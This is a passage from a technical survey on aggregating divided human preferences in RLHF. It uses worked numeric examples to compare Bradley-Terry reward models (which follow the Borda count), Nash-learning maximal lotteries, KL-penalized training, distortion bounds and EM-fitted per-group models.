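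The ranges for large populations are wider because nobody has measured the rates of cycles there directly. The bottom of the range for three responses is close to the rate for triples of parties and politicians in national surveys. The top is about half of the 6.25 percent expected if every possible division of opinion were equally likely. It allows for the fact that responses differ in many qualities and have no equivalent of the left-to-right line along which parties can be placed. A rate below 1 percent seems most likely, because cycles are rare in large electorates and sampling error explains the ones in TASTE well.

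These figures don't apply to long lists of responses. Ten responses form 120 triples, so a rate of 1 percent per triple would mean an average of 1.2 cyclic triples per prompt. These cycles would probably be concentrated in the most contested prompts, and many would involve only responses that lose to a clear favorite. But a developer who samples dozens of responses per prompt should expect some cycles even in a large, fairly orderly population.

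Researchers could narrow the estimates with existing data. Zhu and colleagues have released each designer's choices, so anyone can count how many TASTE prompts lack a Condorcet winner. In the HPSv2 test set, ten people ranked nine AI-generated images for each of 400 prompts, and a count using all ten rankings would have less sampling error than one using panels of five. The sushi data could show whether majority preferences among 5,000 people form cycles, though taste in sushi is a very different subject from chatbot responses.

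*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) may be the most promising source for text. It collected ratings and pairwise choices from many people on alternative responses to the same open-ended question. The ratings could show whether majorities cycle if enough of the same people rated at least three responses to a question. The pairwise choices would help if they cover all three pairs in a set of three responses.

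A new round of Community Alignment could settle much of the question if labelers ranked all four responses instead of choosing a favorite. Their rankings would show which response the majority prefers in every pair, using responses that were deliberately made diverse.

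## What one reward model does with disagreement

A reward model ranks responses in a single order, which cannot match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. Such cycles are probably rare in large populations, but a reward model's ranking can also differ from the majority preference when there is no cycle.

### When scores can match every majority

Liu and colleagues prove that when no pair of responses ties, some set of scores gives the majority winner of every pair the higher score if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

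One half of the proof is that scores cannot reproduce a majority cycle. Each response in the cycle would need a higher score than the next, so the first would have to score higher than itself.

Conversely, if there is no cycle, some response beats all the others, because a set without a Condorcet winner always contains a cycle. That response gets the highest score. The remaining responses have no cycle either, so one of them beats the rest and gets the second-highest score. Repeating this step scores every response so that each one beats all those with lower scores.

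The theorem concerns only the order of the scores. In the two-group panel, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C match every majority, and so do scores of 300, 2 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the differences between scores to reproduce the size of each majority. Under this model the odds multiply, so if 60 percent of labelers prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, odds of 1.5 to 1 each time, the odds of A over C must be 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. In the two-group panel everyone prefers B to C, so nearly everyone would have to prefer A to C, but only 60 percent do.

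The theorem also shows only that suitable scores exist. It does not guarantee that training will find them, and in the two-group panel training fails to find them.

### Why the usual fit follows the Borda count

Suppose labelers compare every pair of responses to a single prompt equally often, and each response can receive any score r. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the pooled preference P(y over z) as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is the logistic function.

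Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. A small increase in y's score makes the choices between y and z more probable if the model underestimates y's share, and less probable if it overestimates it. The size of the effect is exactly the gap, P(y over z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best fit, the gaps for each response cancel out across its rivals:

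Σ P(y over z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summing over every z other than y.

Under the first-order condition, each response's predicted shares have the same total as its actual shares, even if the prediction for every pair is wrong.

Adding one half to both sides, as if y had tied with itself, makes the right-hand side a sum over all the responses, including y. This sum depends on y only through r(y) and rises with it, so a response with a larger total on the left must have a higher score. The left-hand total before adding the half, divided by the number of rivals, is the average share by which the response beats a random alternative. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score, and it gives the same order as the Borda count.

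Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Later authors rediscovered it several times before Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

### Both panels give B the top score

In the two-group panel, B gets 40 percent of the votes against A and 100 percent against C, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 70 percent.

| | Two-group panel: Borda score | Fitted score | Cyclic panel: Borda score | Fitted score |
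|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 | 55% | 0.34 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 42.5% | 0 |

Only differences between fitted scores matter, so C's score is set at zero. B comes first in both panels. In the two-group panel, the fitted model predicts that 42 percent of labelers prefer A to B, but 60 percent do. Liu and colleagues use a smaller version of the same example, with three labelers against two, to show that RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner.

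In the cyclic panel, the order ABC would contradict only the narrowest majority, C's 55–45 win over A. The fitted order, BAC, contradicts that majority and also A's 60–40 win over B.

Departures from the majority may well be more common than cycles. In the surveys from 253 national elections, only one election lacked a Condorcet winner, but the Borda winner differed from the Condorcet winner about 7 percent of the time.

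A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so its Borda score is above 50 percent. The average over all responses is exactly 50 percent, so the Condorcet winner never has the lowest score. But it can miss first place even when a large majority ranks it first. Suppose most labelers rank A first and B second, and the others rank B first and A last. With three responses, B gets the top score unless A's supporters make up at least two-thirds of the panel. With ten responses, that threshold rises to 90 percent, because the minority places eight other responses above A in addition to B.

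### How the choice of rivals changes the winner

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives it is compared with. If a developer draws pairs at random from a language model's output, common responses count for more than rare ones. In the two-group panel, B outscores A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. B's advantage comes entirely from beating C unanimously, so if the language model seldom produced C, the reward model would favor A, even though the labelers' preferences were the same.

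Near-copies have the same effect. If the set contained A, B, C and three rewordings of A that labelers considered equally good, C would be one response in six, and A would overtake B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the weaknesses that reward models inherit from the Borda count. This matters because language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

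### Whether B is the wrong answer

B's first place in the two-group panel is a failure only if the majority's favorite should win. All 100 labelers rank B first or second, while 40 rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, while critics say it rewards blandness.

Whether A or B serves the panel better depends on how strongly the labelers feel, which the pooled votes don't show. If B replaces A, 60 labelers get their second choice instead of their first, and 40 get their first choice instead of their last. B is better in total if the average gain is more than one and a half times the average loss. That would be true if every step in a ranking mattered equally, but not if the 60 thought B was terrible and the 40 had only a mild preference for it.

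A developer who uses a reward model in effect chooses the Borda count's answer to this question, usually without meaning to. This is defensible when a bland answer does little harm, as with a request for an everyday recipe. It is harder to defend if B's extra weight comes from a third response that was never a serious option.

### What real reward models add

Actual reward models use one neural network to score the text of every response to every prompt, so they can't set each response's score independently. Halpern and colleagues review a result by Ge and colleagues on the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Such a model can give the lower score to a response that every labeler prefers. One set of weights must fit all the comparisons, and fitting many of the others can reverse a unanimous preference. This can't happen when each score is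 set independently, since a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

Because a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, it can score similar prompts alike. When it does, single labels spread across many similar prompts act much like repeated votes on one prompt. The Borda result can therefore apply, at least roughly, to data in which no two people judged the same pair.

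### When each pair has a single verdict

Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice reward models follow majority preferences more closely than the Borda result suggests. They assume that labelers compare every pair of responses to a prompt and that each pair gets exactly one label, though different people may label different pairs. The sum of a response's shares is then its number of wins, and ranking options by wins is called the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it comes first. If there is no cycle, each response has one fewer win than the one above it in the majority ranking, so the scores follow the whole ranking.

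The result is correct but is weak evidence about the population, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If three members of the two-group panel each label a different pair, A wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the rest of the time. The fit therefore correctly identifies B as the winner of the recorded labels more often than A, although A is the panel's Condorcet winner.

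Xiao and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI procedure in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. If one person ranks the whole set, the recorded Condorcet winner is that person's favorite.

The second result from Xiao and colleagues is more useful for a developer with several labels per pair. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores, the fit again follows the Copeland rule. They assume that every labeler ranks all the responses. In the two-group panel, A now has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. In the cyclic panel, each response has one win, so all three receive the same score.

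Both results need a small correction. A response that wins every recorded comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. The proof by Xiao and colleagues uses the first-order condition, which holds only for finite scores. Adding a small penalty for large scores fixes this without changing the order of the responses. The penalty adds a term to the first-order condition that also rises with r(y), so a response with more wins still has a higher score.

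Reducing the votes to majority labels discards information about disagreement. The two-group panel produces the same labels as a panel in which all 100 people hold the ranking ABC, so the labels contain no record of the 40 who rank A last. Small panels also often get the majority wrong, and fitting the reward model to the full votes would at least take into account which comparisons were close.

Xiao and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They consider five people split three to two, and object that a language model that always produced the majority's choice would ignore the other two.

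### How training concentrates output on one response

Training a language model to maximize the reward model's scores can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider two responses where preferences split 51–49 in favor of the first, which therefore scores slightly higher. The language model gets the highest average score by always giving the first response, so training for the highest average score eliminates the second. They call this *preference collapse*, and it would happen even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly.

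Developers usually counter this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new response probabilities have moved from the original ones. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, the best solution then has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β).

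Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller β makes the factors more unequal. If both responses in the 51–49 example start out equally likely, a β of 1 leaves the output at 51–49, a β of 0.1 makes it 60–40, and a β of 0.01 makes it 98–2.

The next table applies the formula to the two-group panel, using the fitted scores and equal starting probabilities.

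| Penalty weight β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 95.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

The penalty offers little protection against collapse, as the last row shows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that it prevents collapse because any response the starting model could give keeps some probability. Those responses do keep some probability, but a user who asked the same question 100 times would probably never see A. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty's role better. Maximizing the average score pushes the model toward a single response, and the penalty only works against that pressure, so the outcome depends on careful tuning.

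The formula also assumes that the language model can reach the best solution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't, in a setting where every output is either valid or invalid. The ideal model would spread its output over all the valid responses. If the network can't represent that spread, a small β favors whichever achievable model has the largest share of valid output, even if that model produces only a few different responses. The three responses in the cyclic panel have equal scores after a majority vote, so the formula leaves their starting proportions unchanged, but actual training could still settle on one of them.

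Another drawback of the penalty is that it preserves the starting model's biases along with its variety. Suppose the starting model gives A 90 percent of the time and B and C 5 percent each. With β at 0.1, a model trained on the two-group panel's scores would give A 46 percent of the time and B 54 percent. That balance comes from the starting model, even though it looks like a fair reflection of a divided panel. Xiao, Li and colleagues note that stopping training early is only a partial remedy, because training is moving toward a biased solution.

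One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the optimal language model gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the reward model's score. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the ratio of any two responses' probabilities then equals the ratio of labelers' votes between them. In experiments with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a version of this method reduced the gap between the language model's output and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent compared with standard RLHF.

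The method can match only the preferences that the reward model represents. In the two-group panel, its target would be the proportions in the table's first row, with C in 11 percent of answers, although all 100 labelers prefer B to C. B would also appear more often than A, although 60 labelers rank A first. A single score can show that A is less widely acceptable than B, but not that A is one group's favorite and the other's last choice. Softer optimization therefore makes lower-scored responses reappear in order of their scores, whether or not any labeler ranks them first.

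## What pooled game-theoretic targets do with disagreement

A developer who uses a pooled game-theoretic target looks for an output that no alternative beats. This search works even when there are majority cycles. When there is no cycle, it usually selects a single response, even if many labelers dislike it.

### A game on pooled preferences

Imagine two players who each choose a distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. Each player draws one response from their distribution, and a randomly chosen labeler picks the better of the two. A player's payoff is the chance that the labeler picks their response. Munos and colleagues define the target as the distribution π with the best worst-case payoff:

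max over π, min over π′, of P(π over π′).

Here P(π over π′) is the pooled preference averaged over responses drawn from π and π′. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee an average preference above one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some distribution guarantees at least one half. If both players use that distribution, neither gains by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

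Voting theorists usually call this solution a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing it in 1965 and Fishburn with developing it in the 1980s. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that Nash learning from human feedback and several of its variants lead to maximal lotteries. For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from a starting model, the Nash learning solution and the maximal lottery are identical.

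### Solving the cyclic panel

It is easiest to work with margins, the share of labelers who prefer one response minus the share who prefer the other. In the cyclic panel, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.1. Suppose a language model gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its average margin is then

- 0.1c − 0.2b against an opponent who always gives A;
- 0.2a − 0.4c against one who always gives B;
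- 0.4b − 0.1a against one who always gives C.

At the solution, none of these three margins can be negative. Any distribution ties with itself, so the margins weighted by a, b and c must sum to zero. If all three probabilities are positive, each margin must then be zero. This gives c = 2b and a = 2c, so the solution is 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C.

The vote shares confirm this. Against the mixture, C wins 55 percent of the time when it meets A, 30 percent when it meets B and 50 percent when it meets itself:

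0.55 × 4/7 + 0.30 × 1/7 + 0.50 × 2/7 = 0.50.

The same sum is also one half for A and for B. Since no single response beats the mixture, no combination of them can.

Each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other two*. A has the largest share because B beats C so decisively, a contest in which A plays no part. The same rule holds for every cycle of three, and its results can look odd next to what labelers actually want:

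| Response | Labelers who rank it first | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 57% |
| B | 35 | 14% |
| C | 25 | 29% |

B is the first choice of more labelers than C but appears half as often. It also has the highest Borda score of the three, so a reward model would favor it. The mismatch is larger in the alternative panel from the first section, which has the same pooled preferences but different rankings. There, 40 labelers rank B first and 15 rank C first, and the output is the same.

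Munos and colleagues present their example of a cycle among three responses as evidence that the target reflects a diverse population. The population has three types of people, and the solution gives each response close to a third of the output. But each type has an opinion about only one pair of responses, and the pairwise margins make each response's share equal to the share of people who have no opinion about it. The result resembles proportional representation only because the three types are almost the same size.

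### When the solution is a single response

In the two-group panel, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. A language model that gave B or C with any probability w would lose to an opponent that always gave A, by an average margin of 0.2w. The only solution is therefore to give A every time, and the 40 labelers who rank A last never see either response they prefer.

Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if no two responses tie, a solution that always gives the same response exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Always giving that winner is then the only solution, because any output that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average, as in the two-group panel. Conversely, if always giving response y is a solution, y cannot lose to any other response, and since there are no ties, it must beat them all.

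Without ties, the solution can't mix exactly two responses, because always giving the one that beats the other would beat the mixture. The solution therefore contains either one response or at least three. Liu and colleagues also show that it only includes responses from the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. A response in that group can still be left out. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but three of them get a third of the output each and the fourth gets none.

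The single response need not be anybody's favorite. In Miller's example with three voters, the target would always give v, which nobody ranks first.

The switch from a mixture to a single response is abrupt. If four of the cyclic panel's 30 BCA labelers changed their ranking to BAC, C's lead over A would shrink to 51–49, and C would still get 32 percent of the output. If two more changed, A would be the Condorcet winner and C would get nothing. Munos and colleagues describe the solution as varying smoothly with the makeup of the population, unlike the response that a reward model favors. That is true within a cycle, but not at the point where a cycle forms or breaks, and a small panel can easily be wrong about whether the population's preferences form a cycle.

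### Training toward the solution

With three responses, the solution takes a few lines of algebra. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so Munos and colleagues approximate the solution by training. They fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. The language model then produces a response, an opponent produces another, and the preference model's estimate is the reward.

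If the opponent is always the starting model, training finds the best reply to that model, but that reply may lose to another opponent. If the opponent is the current model (*self-play*), the best reply changes as the model does. Suppose a model trained on the cyclic panel mostly gives A. C then wins most often, so C becomes more common, which favors B, which in turn favors A again. Standard self-play methods can circle the solution forever without reaching it. The average of the models over time converges, but using it would mean storing many past versions of a very large model.

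Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, trains the current model against an opponent partway between it and the starting model. They prove that the current model itself converges to the solution. After T steps, its KL divergence from the solution is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The proof covers an idealized model that can set each response's probability separately. In a text summarization experiment with real language models, a large AI judge preferred the best Nash-MD version to a model trained with a reward model 59.8 percent of the time. The rate was 48.9 percent for pure self-play and 14.8 percent for training only against the starting model. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with reward training isn't fair, because the two approaches learned from different models of preference.

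Many later methods are variations on self-play. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* lists eight, including SPPO, whose idealized update is easy to state:

new probability of y ∝ current probability of y × exp(step size × y's win rate against the current model).

In the two-group panel, suppose all three responses start out equally common. Under this rule, B gains at first because its unanimous wins over C give it the highest win rate. But C soon becomes rare, so those wins count for less. Once C makes up less than a fifth of the output, A has a higher win rate than B and eventually takes over. A reward model fitted to the original comparisons, by contrast, would still credit B for beating C after the language model had stopped producing C.

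### What the penalty changes

As with reward training, developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from a reference model, normally the one they started with. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: the preference model is more accurate for responses like those it was trained on, and the reference model may be known to be safe. Each player in the game pays τ times the KL divergence between their distribution and the reference. The penalized game always has exactly one solution, even when responses tie, and it satisfies

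probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(y's win rate against the solution/τ).

This is the formula for penalized reward training, with a win rate in place of the fixed score. The next table shows its results for both panels when the reference model gives A, B and C equally often.

| Penalty weight τ | Two-group panel: A, B, C | Cyclic panel: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36%, 37%, 27% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
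| 0.1 | 64%, 31%, 5% | 44%, 34%, 22% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9%, the rest under 0.1% | 58%, 17%, 25% |
| No penalty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 57%, 14%, 29% |

In the two-group panel, a strong penalty keeps C common enough for B to stay slightly ahead of A, which is also how a reward model would rank them. At τ = 0.1, B still has 31 percent of the output, but most of that share comes from the reference model rather than from the 40 labelers who prefer B. If the reference model produced A 90 percent of the time and B and C 5 percent each, B's share at the same τ would be 2 percent, even with the same labeler preferences.

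### Whether minority preferences survive

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without a penalty, because it mixes several responses when there is no Condorcet winner, and under the Luce model a winner becomes very unlikely as the number of responses grows. But a winner becomes unlikely because a small panel misjudges close contests, so the conclusion doesn't hold for a large population.

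Liu and colleagues prove that reward training and Nash learning both select the Condorcet winner if the population's pooled preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and no two responses tie. A developer who polled more labelers from such a population would therefore see the variety in the model's responses disappear.

Real electorates nearly always have a Condorcet winner. If labelers resemble voters in this respect, an unpenalized game would nearly always settle on one response when the list is short and the panel is large. In the two-group panel, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on A despite considerable disagreement, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that such a lottery spreads its weight over several options when there is debate among them.

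A mixed solution can still exclude every answer that a minority prefers. Suppose A comes in three wordings, and small differences in taste make the majorities among them cyclic. The 60 labelers still prefer every wording of A to B, and the other 40 still rank all three wordings last. There is now no Condorcet winner, so the solution mixes the three wordings and never gives B. With hundreds of sampled responses, many of them near-copies, much of the variety that Liu and colleagues' theorem predicts could be among wordings of the same answer.

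A developer who wants each group's favorite to appear in proportion to the group's size needs a method designed for that purpose.

### The case for the target when cycles are rare

The best argument for the game-theoretic target is that the unpenalized game always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists, while a reward model may not. In the national election surveys, the Borda winner differed from the Condorcet winner far more often than a Condorcet winner was missing, so most of the practical difference between the two targets would arise in populations with no cycle at the top. Whether the game's choice is an improvement depends on whether the majority's favorite should win over a more widely acceptable response.

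The target also depends less on which responses labelers compared. With enough data, the share of people who prefer A to B is the same whether or not C was in the dataset. Munos and colleagues point out that this helps developers who train in several rounds. A reward model's scores become outdated as the language model's output changes, but developers can keep a preference model's old data and add to it.

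Exact duplicates do no harm. If the cyclic panel's list contained a second copy of A, the two copies would share A's 4/7 and B and C would keep their weights. Near-copies are another matter. Halpern and colleagues note that they can change the solution however close the copy is, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose 51 of 100 labelers prefer A to B, so the output is always A. The developer then adds A*, a lightly edited version of A, and the labelers rank the three responses as follows:

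| Labelers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | A* | A | B |
| 49 | B | A* | A |
| 2 | A | B | A* |

All but two labelers rank A and its edited version, A*, next to each other, and A still beats B by 51 to 49. But B beats A* by 51 to 49, and A* beats A by 98 to 2, which completes a cycle. B's weight grows with the margin between A* and A, so B rises from zero to 96 percent of the output. That margin can be this large even if the edit only fixed a comma, because pooled preferences don't record how strongly labelers prefer one response to another.

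### How much welfare the target can lose

The same missing information limits how well any method can serve people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured this limit in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person values each response from 0 to 1, and that a person who values y at u and z at v chooses y with probability σ(η(u − v)), where σ is the logistic function and η describes how closely choices follow values. If η is 1, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 only 73 percent of the time. If η is 5, they pick it 99.3 percent of the time.

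The *loss ratio*, which they call distortion, is the highest average value that any output could achieve, divided by the average value of the output that a method produces. A ratio of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues proved that for the game-theoretic target, this ratio is never more than

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For an unpenalized reward model, they prove that the worst case is at most the square of this number, and at least about η when η is large.

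| η | Game-theoretic target: worst case | Reward model: worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof for the game-theoretic target is short. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens toward the ends. Let ℓ be the average slope between 0 and η, which is (σ(η) − ½)/η. The curve's shape then implies that

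σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv)

for any values u and v between 0 and 1. Now compare the game's solution with the output that people would value most on average. The solution never loses on average, so its chance of winning is at least one half. Averaging the inequality over everyone therefore gives 0 ≤ U/4 − ℓU*, where U is the average value of the solution and U* that of the best output. So U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above.

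No method can guarantee better from anonymous data with one comparison per person. Suppose η is 5, and about 20 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response because its preference is strong, but each choice counts as only one vote, and the majority's weak preference for the others balances it. Every comparison therefore splits about 50–50, and the pooled data don't show which response is special, even though it is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08. With a long list of responses, a method can only guess, and it will usually guess wrong.

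When a penalty holds the language model near its reference, the gap between the two targets widens, and reward training's worst case can grow exponentially with η. The exponential growth occurs when labelers mostly compared responses A and B with a third response, C, that the penalty keeps rare. The scores of A and B then reflect how each did against C, when the choice that matters is between A and B. The game-theoretic target keeps its guarantee for any reference model and any penalty, measured against the best output that stays equally close to the reference.

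It's hard to estimate η for real labelers. In the study that repeated comparisons after three days, people were about as consistent as they would be if they made a mistake on one choice in five, which would make η times the typical difference in value about 1.4. If two typical responses differ in value by a quarter of the full range, η is about 5.5 and the target's worst case is about 2.8. That would be a weak guarantee, though better than reward training's.

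A target with a better worst case can also do worse for some populations. Suppose η is 10 and the labelers in the two-group panel value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. The game-theoretic target gives A, worth 0.6 on average, while B would be worth 0.7. The loss ratio is 1.17, far below the limit of 5, but a reward model would have given B, with no loss.

For the 40 labelers who rank A last, the output is worth nothing, so their loss ratio is infinite. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee covers the population as a whole but not groups within it. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average loss ratio of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a policy that could respond differently to different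 groups.

### The cost of modeling every pair

These guarantees assume that the developer knows the pooled preferences or has enough data to estimate them well. A reward model estimates one number per response, but a general preference model, which can represent any pattern of majorities, has to estimate a preference for every pair of responses. There are 45 pairs for ten responses and 4,950 for 100.

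*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares error bounds for a reward model and a general preference model in a simple case. Labelers judge each pair among K responses n times, and the true preferences fit a single score per response. The reward model can combine all the comparisons that involve a response, but the general model in this example uses only the n judgments of each pair. Its error bound is therefore larger, by a factor that grows like √K. At 95 percent confidence, the paper's formulas make the bound about 1.9 times as large for ten responses and 6 times as large for 100.

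A larger upper bound doesn't by itself prove a larger error, but the general model's estimates are noisier here. If every pair is close to even, their standard error is √(K/2) times the reward model's. The example also favors reward models because it assumes there are no cycles to find and treats each pair separately, whereas a neural network can learn from similar pairs. When one score per response doesn't fit the population, as in the two-group panel, a reward model also has an error that more data won't remove.

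Noise in a preference model can produce cycles that the population doesn't have. In the main experiment by Formenti and colleagues, the average prediction of five small preference models disagreed with an AI judge on 24.3 percent of new comparisons. If errors occurred at that rate and were independent across pairs, about 18 percent of triples with a consistent true order would appear cyclic. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster on close pairs, but it is many times higher than any plausible rate of real cycles in a large population. The game would then mix responses because of the model's errors, and training would favor responses the model overrates.

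A compromise is to keep a score for each response and add a separate term for cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* bases this term on each response's position in a small geometric space. In the simplest version, the positions lie on a circle and each response has an advantage over those less than half a turn ahead of it, so these advantages can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The predicted log-odds that people prefer one response to another are the difference in their scores plus this advantage.

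The cyclic panel's log-odds split into a cyclic part and a part explained by a score for each response. The three log-odds around the cycle average 0.48, so the cyclic part alone would make each response beat the next by 62 to 38. The remaining differences fit scores of 0.15 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.22 for C, the same order that a reward model gives.

However, a cyclic part does not imply a majority cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40, the majorities are consistent, but the cyclic part is 0.14 because A's lead over C is smaller than the other two leads imply. The hybrid model could therefore fit better in a population without cycles because it describes the margins more accurately.

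The evidence that the extra part helps is weak. The clearest successes in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* are on data built to contain cycles. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether a model can pick the best of several responses, the hybrid averaged 57.6 percent accuracy with a small language model, compared with 55.9 percent for an ordinary reward model. With a larger language model, the hybrid averaged 71.0 percent and the ordinary reward model 70.1 percent. Removing one of the hybrid's components sometimes improved the score by more than half a point, so gains of this size may be partly noise. With the larger language model, a general preference model without separate scores did no better than the ordinary reward model.

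## How to fit and use per-group models

Pooled reward models and pooled game-theoretic targets leave out who prefers what, but per-group models keep that information. For the two-group panel, a developer would fit one reward model to the 60 labelers who rank the responses ABC and another to the 40 who rank them BCA. In real data, the developer first has to find the groups, which is possible only if the dataset records enough about each labeler.

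### Groups based on declared attributes

The simplest method groups labelers by self-reported attributes such as age, country or politics. A developer can then assign a new user to a group before that user has made any choices. But these attributes often predict very little about a person's preferences.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted an offset and a slope to the scores of each of 1,394 PRISM participants. The offset measures how generously a person scores, and the slope measures how strongly their scores follow those of a shared reward model. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted either number. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographic and psychological traits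 also barely predict how inconsistent a rater is in PRISM and PluriHarms. Neither result directly tests whether demographic groups prefer different responses, because both concern how people use a rating scale.

Attributes seem to matter more when the content concerns them. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) gives the example of LGBTQ annotators judging homophobic content. Political leaning mattered in a Pew survey that *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analyzes. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next car. In the preferences estimated from the answers, "not at all likely" ranked first for Republicans and second for people who leaned toward neither party. But people's plans for their own cars are weak evidence about which chatbot answers they would choose.

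### Groups based on choices

A developer can instead group labelers by the choices they make. Comparing labelers directly works only if they judged many of the same pairs, which is rare in preference data. Reward models make grouping possible without this overlap. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each labeler to the model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability, refits each model to its assigned labelers' comparisons, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes a method of this kind.

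Assigning each labeler to exactly one group overstates what a few choices can reveal. A *mixture model* gives each labeler a probability of belonging to each group. Developers usually fit one by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

- **Expectation.** For each labeler, multiply each group's current share of the population by the probability of all that labeler's choices under the group's reward model. Rescale the results to add up to 1. These are the labeler's membership probabilities.
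- **Maximization.** Refit each group's reward model to all the comparisons, weighting each labeler's comparisons by their probability of belonging to that group. Set the group's share to the average of those probabilities.

Suppose five labelers each see a long and a short answer to each of five prompts, and they choose the long answer 5, 4, 4, 1 and 0 times. The developer assumes there are two groups of labelers, each with its own fixed chance of choosing the long answer. The developer starts by guessing that the groups are equal in size and that these chances are 60 and 40 percent.

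For a labeler who chose the long answer four times out of five, the first group's probability is proportional to 0.6⁴ × 0.4 and the second's to 0.4⁴ × 0.6. The first is 3.375 times as large, so this labeler has a 77 percent probability of belonging to the first group. For the five labelers in order, the probabilities are 88, 77, 77, 23 and 12 percent. Their average, 55 percent, becomes the first group's new share. Each group's chance of choosing the long answer is then re-estimated from all the labelers' choices, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to that group, and the process repeats.

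| Round | First group's share | First group chooses long | Second group chooses long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 78% | 29% |
| 2 | 59% | 86% | 13% |
| 3 | 60% | 87% | 10% |

Further rounds change almost nothing. EM never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so developers should run it from several starting points.

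The groups that EM finds may differ in how carefully they label rather than in taste. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses EM to separate casual users from attentive ones. If one group has clear preferences and another group's choices look random, the developer has probably separated careful labelers from careless ones. Training a model for the second group would then only reproduce noise.

### What the data must contain

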